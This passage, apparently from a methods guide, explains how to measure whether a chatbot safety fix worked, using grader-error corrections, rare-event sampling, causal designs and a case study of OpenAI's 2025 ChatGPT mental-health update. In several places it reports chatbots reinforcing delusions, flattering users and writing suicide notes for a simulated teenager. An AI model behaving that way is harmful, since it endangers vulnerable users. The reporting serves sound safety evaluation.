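variance of corrected rate = [V(measured rate) + t² × V(sensitivity) + (1 − t)² × V(false positive rate)] / (sensitivity − false positive rate)²

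V is the variance of each estimate and t is the corrected rate. If the grader has labelled another 100,000 conversations and the corrected rate is 0.1%, the interval runs from about 0.04% to 0.16%. Treating the error rates as known would give a misleadingly narrow interval of 0.07% to 0.13%. About two-thirds of the variance comes from the false positive rate and only 6% from sensitivity, so human reviewers have to spend most of their effort confirming that harmless conversations are harmless.

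*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of this interval that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each error count, so that a grader with no mistakes in a small validation sample is not treated as error-free. Another approach is the bootstrap, which redraws the data thousands of times with replacement and repeats the calculation each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to correct a language model's judgements of whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. Each round varied the grader's sensitivity and specificity (the share of negatives it labels correctly). Each round also redrew whole papers, because comments on the same paper are related, and a chatbot company could redraw whole users for the same reason.

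Human labels also contain errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) describes how people miss more cases when cases are rare, and recommends adjusting how often labellers see known positives in the items used for feedback. Pinterest checks its grader against the majority vote of three reviewers, which proved more accurate than a single review. In one comparison in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), changing just 7 of 600 labels would have erased the difference between two conditions.

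### Getting more from a few human labels

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, skips the separate error rates. It takes the grader's rate in the large sample and subtracts the average amount by which the grader's labels exceeded people's in the small one. A tuned version gives the grader less influence when its labels are less informative. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that even the untuned version is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Their formulas give these margins for the medicines example, with 20,000 human labels, 100,000 grader labels and a true rate of 0.1%:

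| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.044 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.059 |
| Prediction-powered, untuned | ±0.053 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | ±0.035 |

With so many false positives, two of the three corrections do worse than ignoring the grader. Lee and colleagues likewise find that a grader improves on human labels only for some combinations of accuracy and true rate. A company can use the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) to calculate in advance how many human labels it needs.

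A simpler option is to have people review everything the grader flags, which in the example is only about 190 of the 100,000 conversations. This removes the false positives, so nobody has to estimate their rate. Confirmed cases then fall from 90 to 45, the correct 50% reduction, provided that the grader misses the same share of cases before and after the fix.

### When the fix changes the grader's mistakes

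The grader's sensitivity may well change after a fix, because the fix changes the answers the grader reads. If retraining removes the blatant cases and leaves the subtle ones, sensitivity might drop from 90% to 60%. If the true number of cases fell from 100 to 50, the number of confirmed cases would then fall from 90 to 30, making a halving look like a fall of two-thirds.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured how often a grader's errors change between versions of an agent, using coding agents whose work could be checked by running tests. Three unchanged graders each compared 20 pairs of agent versions. In 32 of the 60 comparisons, differences in the grader's errors between the two versions detectably distorted the result. Correcting the new version's results with error rates from the old one raised the error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

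The correction introduced so much error partly because it divides by sensitivity minus the false positive rate. That difference is small when the grader is weak, so dividing by it magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that using one set of error rates for two models can even make the worse one look better, with high apparent confidence. Dividing by about 0.9, as in the medicines example, magnifies errors only slightly, but small shifts in the false positive rate still matter because the behaviour is so rare.

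Uncorrected results can also be misleading. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a grader is three percentage points less likely to recognise good answers from the new version than from the old one, so a real improvement of 2 points appears as a loss of 0.25 points. Li points out that rescoring a fixed set of anchor items would not reveal the problem, because those items contain none of the new version's answers.

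Researchers disagree about which correction to use. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it stays unbiased when the validation sample has a different mix of cases from the live traffic, while prediction-powered inference may not. Their argument assumes that the grader's errors depend only on whether an item is truly a case, and Li and Fiedler's results suggest that this often fails when the model changes. It is safer to have people label a fresh random sample in both periods. The sample's mix then matches the live traffic by design, and the tuned prediction-powered method is more precise. If the company cannot label the new version's answers, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends reporting a range of possible values instead of one corrected figure.

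### Events too rare for any practical sample

Some failures are serious enough to matter even when they are too rare for an ordinary sample to measure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, calculate that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 may take about a million samples. They also cite a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day.

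A rare failure can be estimated from fewer samples by making it more common and then correcting for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily. They sample answers from this unsafe copy and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. An answer that the copy gives 50 times as often counts for one-fiftieth as much. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10–20 times fewer answers and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

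Liu and colleagues' method does not change the model. It pauses many half-written answers, makes extra copies of those that seem to be heading towards the failure, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that the estimate stays unbiased. If the company later changes its definition of the failure, it can reuse the same answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a related technique that splits a rare event into stages. For example, three stages with a probability of 1 in 100 each give a probability of one in a million.

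A developer could use these methods to compare the old and new versions of a model. However, the methods of Angell and Liu need access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders usually lack for commercial systems. They also estimate how often a model fails on a given prompt, while prevalence depends on which prompts people send. In tests by Angell and colleagues, innocently rewording a harmful request often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4 model, the probability rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A fix could therefore appear to work very well on a fixed list of prompts but do little in real use.

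In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each prompt in a small set produces the bad behaviour. They fit a line through the ten highest probabilities on a transformed scale, then extend it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts. Using 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of their misuse forecasts. This is too imprecise to confirm that a fix halved the risk, but it could show that a fix cut the risk a thousandfold. The forecast also assumes that future prompts will resemble the tested ones, and people trying to get round a fix have good reason to change their prompts.

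None of these methods covers kinds of failure that nobody has yet thought to define. The classic Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next conversation will reveal a new kind of failure from the number of kinds seen exactly once. If 12 kinds each appear once in 100,000 conversations, that chance is about 12 in 100,000. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, extend this idea to give an upper limit on that chance that stays valid however often the developer checks it. They allow a developer to count a failure as new if none of the existing fixes would address it. They designed the method for testing before release, but a developer could also apply it to random samples of live conversations. For the medicines chatbot, which has 4 million conversations a month, even an upper limit of 0.01% would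 be consistent with 400 such failures a month.

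## What OpenAI's before-and-after figures for ChatGPT show

In the summer of 2025, a series of news articles described people whose delusions had grown during long conversations with chatbots (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026). OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October and announced on 27 October that responses falling short of its standards had become 65–80% less common in three areas: psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms; suicide and self-harm; and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

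The announcement covered hotlines, rerouting and break reminders as well as the retrained model. OpenAI attributes the drops in its figures for severe symptoms and emotional reliance to the model update, but it attributes the drop in its suicide figure to the new model and "additional safeguards" together. Rerouting moves a sensitive conversation from one model to another, so a test of the new model alone cannot measure the added effect of rerouting.

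### How many people the figures concern

OpenAI estimated how many users and messages showed possible signs of each problem. The last column multiplies the estimated share of users by the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported in early October 2025.

| Area | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
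| Suicidal planning or intent (messages also include suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap because one person can show signs of more than one problem. The counts also include some false alarms, which OpenAI accepts to catch enough real cases.

### Three kinds of evidence on one scale

OpenAI estimated the change in how often answers in real traffic did not fully comply with its guidelines. Clinicians rated more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations. Automated graders scored the old and new models on more than 1,000 hard conversations in each area.

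OpenAI reported the first two results as falls in bad answers and the third as a rise in good ones. Comparing them requires converting the automated scores to rates of bad answers. Compliance rose from 27% to 92%, so bad answers fell from 73% to 8%, a relative reduction of 89%.

| Area | Fall in real traffic | Fall in clinicians' ratings | Compliance in automated tests | Fall in automated tests |
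|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% | 94% |
| Earlier model | GPT-5 of 15 August | GPT-4o | GPT-5 of 15 August | GPT-5 of 15 August |

The two largest falls, 89% and 94%, come from new tests that OpenAI built around cases its existing models handled badly. Such tests favour a new model. Suppose two models each give bad answers in 10% of conversations, and their failures are independent. On a test made entirely of the first model's failures, the first would score close to 0% and the second about 90%, though neither is safer.

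Choosing bad conversations for a test can also make an unchanged model appear to improve. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) selected harmful exchanges from the chat histories of 18 people who had experienced delusions. The original replies scored 86.2% for delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief. When the researchers gave the same conversations to GPT-4o, which had written at least 64% of those replies, it scored 50.3%. The score fell by 42% without any fix, although some of the original replies came from other models. OpenAI avoided this error by running the August model on the finished tests, but the tests still favoured a model with different weaknesses.

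Unsafe answers fell by 47% and 44% on two older self-harm tests that OpenAI had not built for this update, compared with 61% on the newer test in the announcement. They also became rarer in eight of nine other categories, including hate and crime, typically by about a quarter, so some of the improvement on self-harm may have come from general changes to the model. The updated model also appeared slightly worse at answering short factual questions, with accuracy on one test falling from 46% to 44% and the rate of made-up answers rising from 49% to 52%.

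The clinicians found the smallest falls in bad answers, and their use of GPT-4o as the baseline doesn't readily explain why. If GPT-4o was worse than the August GPT-5, comparing the new model with GPT-4o should have produced larger falls. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's scores on hard suicide conversations to estimate that about 60% of answers were bad under GPT-4o, 20% under the August GPT-5 and 8% after the October update. By those estimates, bad answers fell 87% from GPT-4o to the October model, while the clinicians found a fall of 52%. Mengesha and colleagues applied their estimates to real conversations, which is a strong assumption because the scores came from deliberately hard tests.

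Disagreement among the clinicians could account for some of the gap. If each clinician judged 85% of answers correctly and made mistakes independently, any two would agree on about 75% of answers, within the 71–77% that OpenAI reported. If bad answers really fell from 50% to 10%, a drop of 80%, these clinicians would record a fall from 50% to 22%, a drop of only 56%. Another possible reason for the gap is that OpenAI had trained the model on the guidelines behind the automated scores.

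### What the announcement leaves out

OpenAI gave no absolute rate of bad answers in real traffic. A 65% fall could mean a drop from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning received one relevant answer a week, the first case would leave 42,000 bad answers a week and the second 4,200. OpenAI also did not separate mild failures from severe ones, so a reply that omits a helpline and a reply that encourages suicide could both count as not fully compliant.

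OpenAI also published its percentages without confidence intervals. For severe symptoms, it reported that the clinicians' comparison covered 677 items, but not how many came from each model. Assuming an even split, the 95% interval around the 39% fall would run from about 26% to 50% if clinicians objected to half of GPT-4o's answers, and from about 13% to 57% if they objected to a fifth. Readers cannot make even this rough calculation for real traffic, because OpenAI did not publish how many conversations it sampled or when they took place. It did warn that its estimates might change materially as its methods and its users' behaviour changed.

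OpenAI's evidence best supports the second of the four claims a developer might make about a fix, that the system behaves differently when tested. Both the clinicians and the automated graders found improvement in every area. For the first claim, that the fix is in place, OpenAI gave a release date for the default model but no breakdown by product or region. The third claim, that bad answers became rarer in real use, relies on OpenAI's own estimates. The test results make such a fall plausible, but outsiders can't check whether it was 65%.

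OpenAI offered no evidence for the fourth claim, that fewer people came to harm, but medical records could supply some. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* searched patient records in the United States and found that conversations with AI had worsened psychosis in 0.013% of patients with a psychosis diagnosis. This figure is not directly comparable to OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages, although the study describes them as converging, because it is a share of patients already diagnosed with psychosis, while OpenAI's figures are shares of all users and all messages. The number of cases was high after the release of GPT-4o, but the study could not establish that the model caused them, and doctors may have become more likely to ask about chatbots as news of such cases spread.

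### What outside tests found

Most outside tests of these models compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, and they produced conflicting results. These comparisons don't measure whether the October update worked.

Kirgis and colleagues had a language model play a trusting user who was drawn towards conspiracy theories or showed early signs of mania. They ran 14 scenarios of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in the ChatGPT app and through the API that software developers use. Two research assistants checked each reply for eight behaviours and scored the strength of each from 1 to 3. In the app, the average score for reinforcing delusions was 3.57 per turn for GPT-4o and 1.06 for GPT-5, which is 70% lower. GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once a turn. The two models referred users to outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start, while GPT-5 did so increasingly as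 the conversation went on.

GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often in the ChatGPT app as through the API, although OpenAI describes the API version as matching the one in ChatGPT. Researchers who tested GPT-4o only through the API, as most do, would have underestimated how often ChatGPT users saw these suggestions.

A Columbia University study found a less certain difference. According to Psychiatric News, the researchers gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 statements suggesting psychosis and 79 neutral ones of similar length, and two clinicians rated the answers. In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, the odds of a less appropriate answer were about 9 times as high for psychotic statements as for neutral ones with GPT-5, 14 times with GPT-4o and 43 times with the free version. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told The Washington Times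 (2026) that the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4o was not statistically meaningful. The two models could still differ in safety, since a rough calculation from the published intervals, treating the versions as independent, puts GPT-5's ratio between a fifth of GPT-4o's and twice it. The poor result for the free version matters more for judging a fix, because an improvement to one version may not reach most users.

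The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, reported that GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o. It sent each model 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drug use. *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* (Quinn) reports that GPT-5 gave harmful content in 63 answers and GPT-4o in 52. If the answers are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a harmful-answer rate 3 percentage points lower for GPT-5 to one 22 points higher. GPT-5 also encouraged the user to continue in 99% of its answers, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, a difference too large to be due to chance.

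The CCDH and Kirgis results can both be right, because they concern different behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues looked mainly at whether the chatbot went along with a user's beliefs, while CCDH looked at whether it supplied dangerous information on request. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe completion", a method meant to give as much help as safety allows. CCDH found that GPT-5 answered some prompts that GPT-4o had refused, often with warnings beside the harmful material.

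There is less evidence on the October update itself. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results from early October with mid-August results for the same 14 prompts. In August, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, and by October the proportions had reversed. The timing fits the 3 October update, but the researchers do not link the two, and OpenAI may have made other changes in between.

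CCDH also had material for a direct comparison. On 16 September, its researchers used an account registered to a fictional 13-year-old and sometimes told ChatGPT that their questions were for a presentation. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content*, the chatbot wrote fictional suicide notes and very low-calorie diet plans. The researchers reported 20 answers to OpenAI. Within two weeks they received one reply, which did not address the harmful content. Resending the same prompts after 3 October would have shown whether the update changed those answers.

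### Risk that builds up over time

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. But Moore and colleagues later found that adding 350 earlier messages to conversations in which users expressed suicidal thoughts raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. Length does not affect every model the same way. 404 Media describes a study in which the safer chatbots became more cautious as delusional conversations went on.

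OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes two further changes. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation when answering a later request that might look harmless alone. It also introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry such signs from one conversation to another for a limited time. In internal tests, OpenAI reported these improvements in "safe-response performance":

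| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across conversations, on GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI did not publish the scores behind these percentages. A 50% improvement could mean that safe answers rose from 40% to 60%, which cuts unsafe answers by a third, or from 60% to 90%, which cuts them by three-quarters. Since no score can exceed 100%, the earlier score was at most 67% if the 50% is a relative rise, and at most 50% if OpenAI meant percentage points. Either way, the earlier version failed at least a third of these tests, a much worse result than the 95% reported in October. The two sets of conversations were different, so this does not show that ChatGPT had become worse.

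OpenAI also rated the summaries, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a false note about a user's suicidal thoughts could affect later conversations. OpenAI's May announcement included figures from tests but none from real traffic. Outsiders who start every test with a new account will miss the summaries, because there are no earlier conversations to summarise.

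Outside tests generally show that later models have improved on GPT-4o. On the conversations that Moore and colleagues replayed, GPT-5.4 scored 15.6% for delusional behaviour, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), which used simulated users in the chatbots' public interfaces, still found high-intensity harm rates of 10–23% for GPT-5.5 and 8–12% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

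Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, ran the largest of these tests. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. It made the simulated users more realistic by using anonymised descriptions of patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic had found in real chats. This makes the test more relevant to real use without exposing private conversations, but it still does not measure how often failures occur in real chats.

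Newer models were far less likely to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. Most would still help with a farewell note or suicide-related fiction when the user's distress should have been apparent, sometimes recommending support in the same reply. A grader that checks only for a helpline number would pass those mixed replies. OpenAI told Axios that the findings showed "encouraging progress" and that it had more work under way.

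## Separating the effect of the fix from everything else that changed

Suppose the medicines company has reliably measured a drop in the rate of dangerous answers between March and May. It still has to show that the retraining caused the drop. Seven other explanations are common, and the company can check for most of them in data it already has.

| Rival explanation | What the company would see |
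|---|---|
| Another update went out at the same time | Behaviours that the fix did not target also became rarer |
| Use is seasonal | The same weeks in earlier years show a similar fall |
| The mix of users changed | The overall rate fell, but the rate within each group of users did not |
| Publicity had drawn in curious people | The rate rose and fell with the news, and many people tried once and left |
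| Attackers lost interest | Attempts fell, but the same share of them succeeded |
| Misusers got better at hiding | The grader finds fewer cases, but human reviewers of a random sample find as many as before |
| The baseline was an unusually bad period | The rate returned to its long-run average and went no lower |

A change in the mix of users is easy to overlook. For example, new users might get dangerous answers in 10 of every 10,000 conversations and established users in 2. If new users account for half the conversations, the overall rate is 6 in 10,000. If their share then drops to a fifth, the overall rate falls 40%, to 3.6 in 10,000, even though neither group is any safer.

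Harmful outcomes may fall after a fix because attackers made fewer attempts for unrelated reasons. The fix itself can also reduce attempts, since some people give up after a few refusals. The number of attempts alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

The effects of updates made close together are hard to separate afterwards. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *reThink Chatbot Evaluation Report* covers a warning and a chatbot that Pornhub showed to people who searched for child abuse material. Pornhub changed both in quick succession between May and August 2023, which made it harder for the evaluators to work out what each change had contributed.

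### Regression to the mean

Suppose the company flags an average of 40 dangerous conversations a week and has set an alarm at 55. One week the count reaches 55, and the company rushes out a filter. The next week the count falls 27%, to 40. The filter may have done nothing, because an ordinary week usually follows an exceptional one, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

If cases arise independently, the count will reach 55 or more by chance in about one week in 70, so the alarm has a roughly even chance of going off at least once a year when nothing is wrong. A company with 20 such alarms would respond to about 15 false alarms a year, and after each one the count would drop, on average, by 27% or more.

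The same thing happens when a company picks out its worst accounts for a warning. Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, gives the expected fall for a group chosen because its first measurement was high:

expected fall = C × σ × (1 − ρ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measurements, ρ is the correlation between the first measurement and the second, and C is how many standard deviations the chosen group's average is above the overall average. For the top fifth of a bell-shaped distribution, C is 1.4. The fall is largest when the first measurement predicts the second poorly. With a standard deviation of $1,350 in yearly medical costs, the costliest fifth of patients would cost an average of $1,417 less the next year if ρ were 0.25, and $472 less if it were 0.75.

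The formula can understate the effect when a few extreme cases dominate, as they often do in misuse. In one small set of skewed health scores, Linden found a change of 8.3 points where the formula predicted 3.4.

Health researchers have learned to distrust falls measured only by comparing before and after. *Health Care Hotspotting* reports a randomised trial of a programme for patients who used hospitals very heavily. Among patients in the programme, admissions fell by 38 percentage points between the six months before enrolment and the six months after, but they fell by a similar amount in the control group. Within 180 days, 62.3% of patients in the programme were back in hospital, compared with 61.7% of the control group.

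A company can reduce the bias from regression to the mean by averaging several baseline periods and leaving out the week that set off the alarm. A control group chosen in the same way deals with it more fully, because both groups will drift back towards the average.

### Six ways to estimate the counterfactual

Each of these designs estimates what would have happened without the fix. They run roughly from strongest to weakest.

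| Design | Comparison | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Randomly chosen users who get the fix, against a group held back | Treating one user does not affect another |
| Staged rollout | Users who already have the fix, against those still waiting, with the order set at random | The same, and users do not change their behaviour because they expect the fix |
| Difference-in-differences | The change where the fix went out, against the change elsewhere | Without the fix, both would have changed by the same amount |
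| Synthetic control | One treated place, against a weighted mix of untreated places | A mix that matched the treated place before would have gone on matching it |
| Interrupted time series | The rate after the fix, against a continuation of the earlier trend | The trend would have continued, and nothing else changed at that moment |
| Simple before and after | The rate after the fix, against the rate before | Nothing else changed |

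Random assignment is the strongest method because news, seasons and other updates affect the groups with and without the fix alike. The groups will still differ by chance, but an ordinary confidence interval accounts for this.

Staged rollouts suit technology companies, which often release features to a growing share of users anyway. If some groups wait longer than others for the fix, the company can also measure how far the rate drifts back towards its average before the fix arrives. *Hotspotters Project*, the plan for a Dutch trial of support for patients with problems in several areas of life, uses waits of two to eight months partly for this reason.

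### An experiment on Nextdoor

Companies rarely publish experiments on their safety features. One exception is *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026), which reports two trials of filters that hid offensive content on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Each trial had 100,000 members, half with the filter and half without.

In the first trial, in 2022, the filter could hide a comment only after a member had reported it and a model had predicted that moderators would vote to remove it. Many people had read the comment by then, so members with the filter saw only 12% fewer offensive comments than members without it. In the second trial, which began in November 2023, software scored posts and comments for toxicity almost as soon as they appeared and hid anything that scored at least 0.70 out of 1. Views of offensive posts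 fell by 95%. The published averages imply that views of offensive comments fell by about 70%.

Neither filter detectably changed how often members visited, how much they read or how much they wrote. In the second trial, the average toxicity of the comments members read fell by 4.8% with the filter, but also by 2.6% without it. In a before-and-after comparison, the whole 4.8% would have looked like the filter's effect.

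Grüning and Katsaros also found no fall in how much offensive content members wrote. That result is weaker than the size of the trials suggests, because few members wrote any. By a rough calculation from the published averages, either trial could have missed a fall of about a quarter. Nextdoor also assigned the filter to readers, so an author of offensive posts lost about the same share of readers whichever group the author was in. The trials therefore could not show whether losing an audience discourages people from writing such posts.

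The evidence for chatbots is more limited. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that flagged flattery, overconfidence and other problems in the chatbots' answers. After two weeks, nearly all the users said they were more aware of the risks, but the researchers could not tell whether this had changed their behaviour, and only a large change would have been detectable in a group that small.

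### Comparing places with and without the fix

When a company releases a fix in some countries first, it can use difference-in-differences:

effect = (after − before, with the fix) − (after − before, without it)

Suppose that dangerous answers fall from 40 to 20 per 100,000 conversations in the countries with the fix, and from 40 to 30 in the others. The effect of the fix is (20 − 40) − (30 − 40) = −10, so it prevented 10 dangerous answers per 100,000 conversations. Without the fix, the rate would have been 30, so the fix cut it by a third, although the total drop was a half.

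Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, call the central assumption "parallel trends". The two groups may start at different levels, but they must be groups that would have changed by the same amount without the fix. If the untreated countries fell from 20 to 15, the fair prediction for treated countries that started at 40 could be a fall of 5, to 35, or a fall of a quarter, to 30. The company should choose between equal amounts and equal proportions before it sees the results.

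Analysts usually check whether the groups followed the same trend before the fix. Roth and colleagues warn that this check often has too little data to detect a real difference. They describe a more cautious method that assumes the groups, without the fix, would have diverged no more than they ever had before it. If the largest earlier divergence was 3 per 100,000, the effect of 10 becomes a range of 7 to 13.

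When countries receive a fix at different times, the standard regression can also be misleading. It compares countries that have just received the fix with countries that received it earlier, whose rates may still be falling because of it. In bad cases, the result can suggest that the fix did harm when it helped everywhere. Comparing each country only with those that have not yet received the fix avoids this.

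Google used difference-in-differences to assess a change to the warning it shows people who appear to be searching for child sexual abuse material. In February 2025 it replaced a message about reporting such material with one that stressed the consequences of seeking it and offered confidential help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared about 697,000 search sessions in nine countries that got the new message with about 372,000 sessions in five European countries that had no warning. The new message reduced the share of sessions in which people searched for such material again by 3.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 5.0.

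The groups had moved together before the change, but the researchers had only about three weeks of earlier data to check this. A second comparison, between people in the same countries who used Google in different languages, failed the check, and the researchers dropped it. Then in March, the arrest of a former Danish politician led curious people to search Google. Many probably searched once and stopped, which would have lowered the repeat rate in the comparison countries and made the new message look less effective for a time. Umbach and colleagues recommend that companies introduce such warnings through randomised experiments.

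Synthetic control helps when no single country makes a good comparison. Suppose the treated country had a rate of 40 before the fix, while two untreated countries had rates of 30 and 50. An equal mix of those two also gives 40. If their rates later fall to 24 and 40, the mix predicts 32 for the treated country, so an actual rate of 20 would be 12 below the prediction. In practice, analysts choose weights so that the mix matches the treated country over many weeks before the fix. Researchers have applied this method to deepfake forums.

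### Following one system over time

If the fix reaches everyone at once, the company has no untreated group. An interrupted time series uses the trend from before the fix as the comparison instead. If the rate had been falling by 1 per 100,000 each week and was 40 when the fix went out, the trend predicts 30 ten weeks later. A measured rate of 20 would suggest that the fix lowered the rate by 10. The analysis usually estimates the immediate change in the rate and the change in its slope separately, because a filter can act at once while users may take weeks to adapt.

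*Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) used this design on Ahmia, a dark web search engine. When people searched for banned terms linked to child abuse material, Ahmia showed them a warning with links to help. The researchers compared the 70 days before the warnings were redesigned with the 70 days after. The share of warnings that led to a click on a help link rose from 8.73% to 15.67%, with a jump when the new warnings launched and no sign of an earlier trend.

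The time series could not show what had caused the jump, because Ahmia had changed the page's layout as well as its wording. To partly separate these effects, the researchers had arranged for Ahmia to choose at random among eight persuasive messages and a neutral one on every tenth day. Users clicked on 12.17% of warnings with the neutral message, so roughly half of the rise probably came from the new page rather than persuasive wording. All eight persuasive messages did better than the neutral one, and the most effective described the harm to children.

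Although clicks on help links rose, Ó Ciardha and colleagues detected no change in the share of searches that used banned terms. Their interval ran from a 25% fall in the odds to a 13% rise. Ahmia keeps no record of individual users, so they could not tell whether particular people had stopped.

A simple before-and-after comparison has no untreated group or trend to compare against, but it can still be convincing when the effect is immediate and very large. If a company switches off image uploads and harmful edits of uploaded photos drop to zero within the hour, no control group is needed to attribute the drop to the change.

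### When users move between the groups

All of these comparisons become unreliable if the fix also affects people in the untreated group, a problem called interference. Pouget-Abadie, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2017), who worked with LinkedIn data, say in *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms* that companies can rarely assume that interference is absent on large platforms.

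Spillover between groups is especially likely with account bans and filters, because a blocked user can open another account. Suppose a company splits its users into two equal groups, each of which would normally misuse the chatbot successfully 1,000 times a week. A filter stops 500 of these attempts in the first group. The people behind 300 of those 500 open new accounts, which happen to be assigned to the second group, and succeed there. The company counts 500 cases in the first group and 1,300 in the second, so the filter appears to have cut misuse by 62%. But total misuse has fallen only from 2,000 to 1,800, or 10%. If the company gave everyone the filter, opening a new account would not help, and misuse would fall by 50%, provided that nobody found another way around the filter.

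Interference can also make a fix look weaker than it is. In Google's study, someone in the United States who used a VPN, which disguises a user's location, might have been counted as being in Norway, and the reverse. If a tenth of each group really belonged to the other, a true effect of 10 would appear as 8.

Assigning the fix to larger units makes it harder for users to cross between the groups with and without it. A company could treat a whole country, or all the accounts that share a payment card or device, as one unit. This makes the estimate less precise, because 20 countries provide far less independent information than 20 million users.

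A company can detect interference by rolling the fix out in stages. If there is no interference, untreated users should behave the same whether 5% or 50% of other users have the fix. If misuse in the untreated group rises as the rollout grows, people are probably moving there from the treated group. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) develops a formal test that combines data from successive stages and does not require the company to know in advance how users influence one another.

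### Whether a company may withhold a safety fix

Holding back a fix leaves some people exposed to a danger the company knows about. Medical researchers face the same objection whenever they give a control group only the usual care. Their standard answer is clinical equipoise, which *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* defines as honest disagreement among expert practitioners about which treatment is better at the start of a trial.

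Some safety fixes meet that test. A retrained model may refuse people who need help or make new, unforeseen mistakes, so experts could reasonably disagree about whether it is safer overall. The case for withholding a fix is much weaker when the harm is grave and the company already has good evidence that the fix prevents it.

The number of people exposed to the old model also matters. If the medicines company kept 1% of its traffic on the old model for a month, that group would have 40,000 conversations. At the old rate of 1 in 2,000, they would contain about 20 dangerous answers, compared with 8 at the new rate, so the experiment would cause about 12 extra dangerous answers. If the company labelled all 40,000 along with 400,000 conversations from everyone else, it would learn that the retraining had cut the rate by between about 35% and 76%. Whether that knowledge justifies 12 extra dangerous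 answers depends on how dangerous they are. The company could exclude teenagers and others at particular risk from the group using the old model, and agree in advance to stop early if the benefit becomes clear.

*Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials* argues that if depriving people of an effective treatment is wrong, depriving them of it for a while also needs a justification. Of the 31 articles it reviewed on medical trials with staggered starts, 13 justified the design partly on the ground that every group would eventually receive the treatment. Releasing a safety fix in stages raises the same issue, even though everyone gets the fix in the end. A company can justify the delay when it cannot release the fix everywhere at once, for instance because it must check each region for faults. Some users then have to wait whatever the order, and choosing the order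 at random adds no delay.

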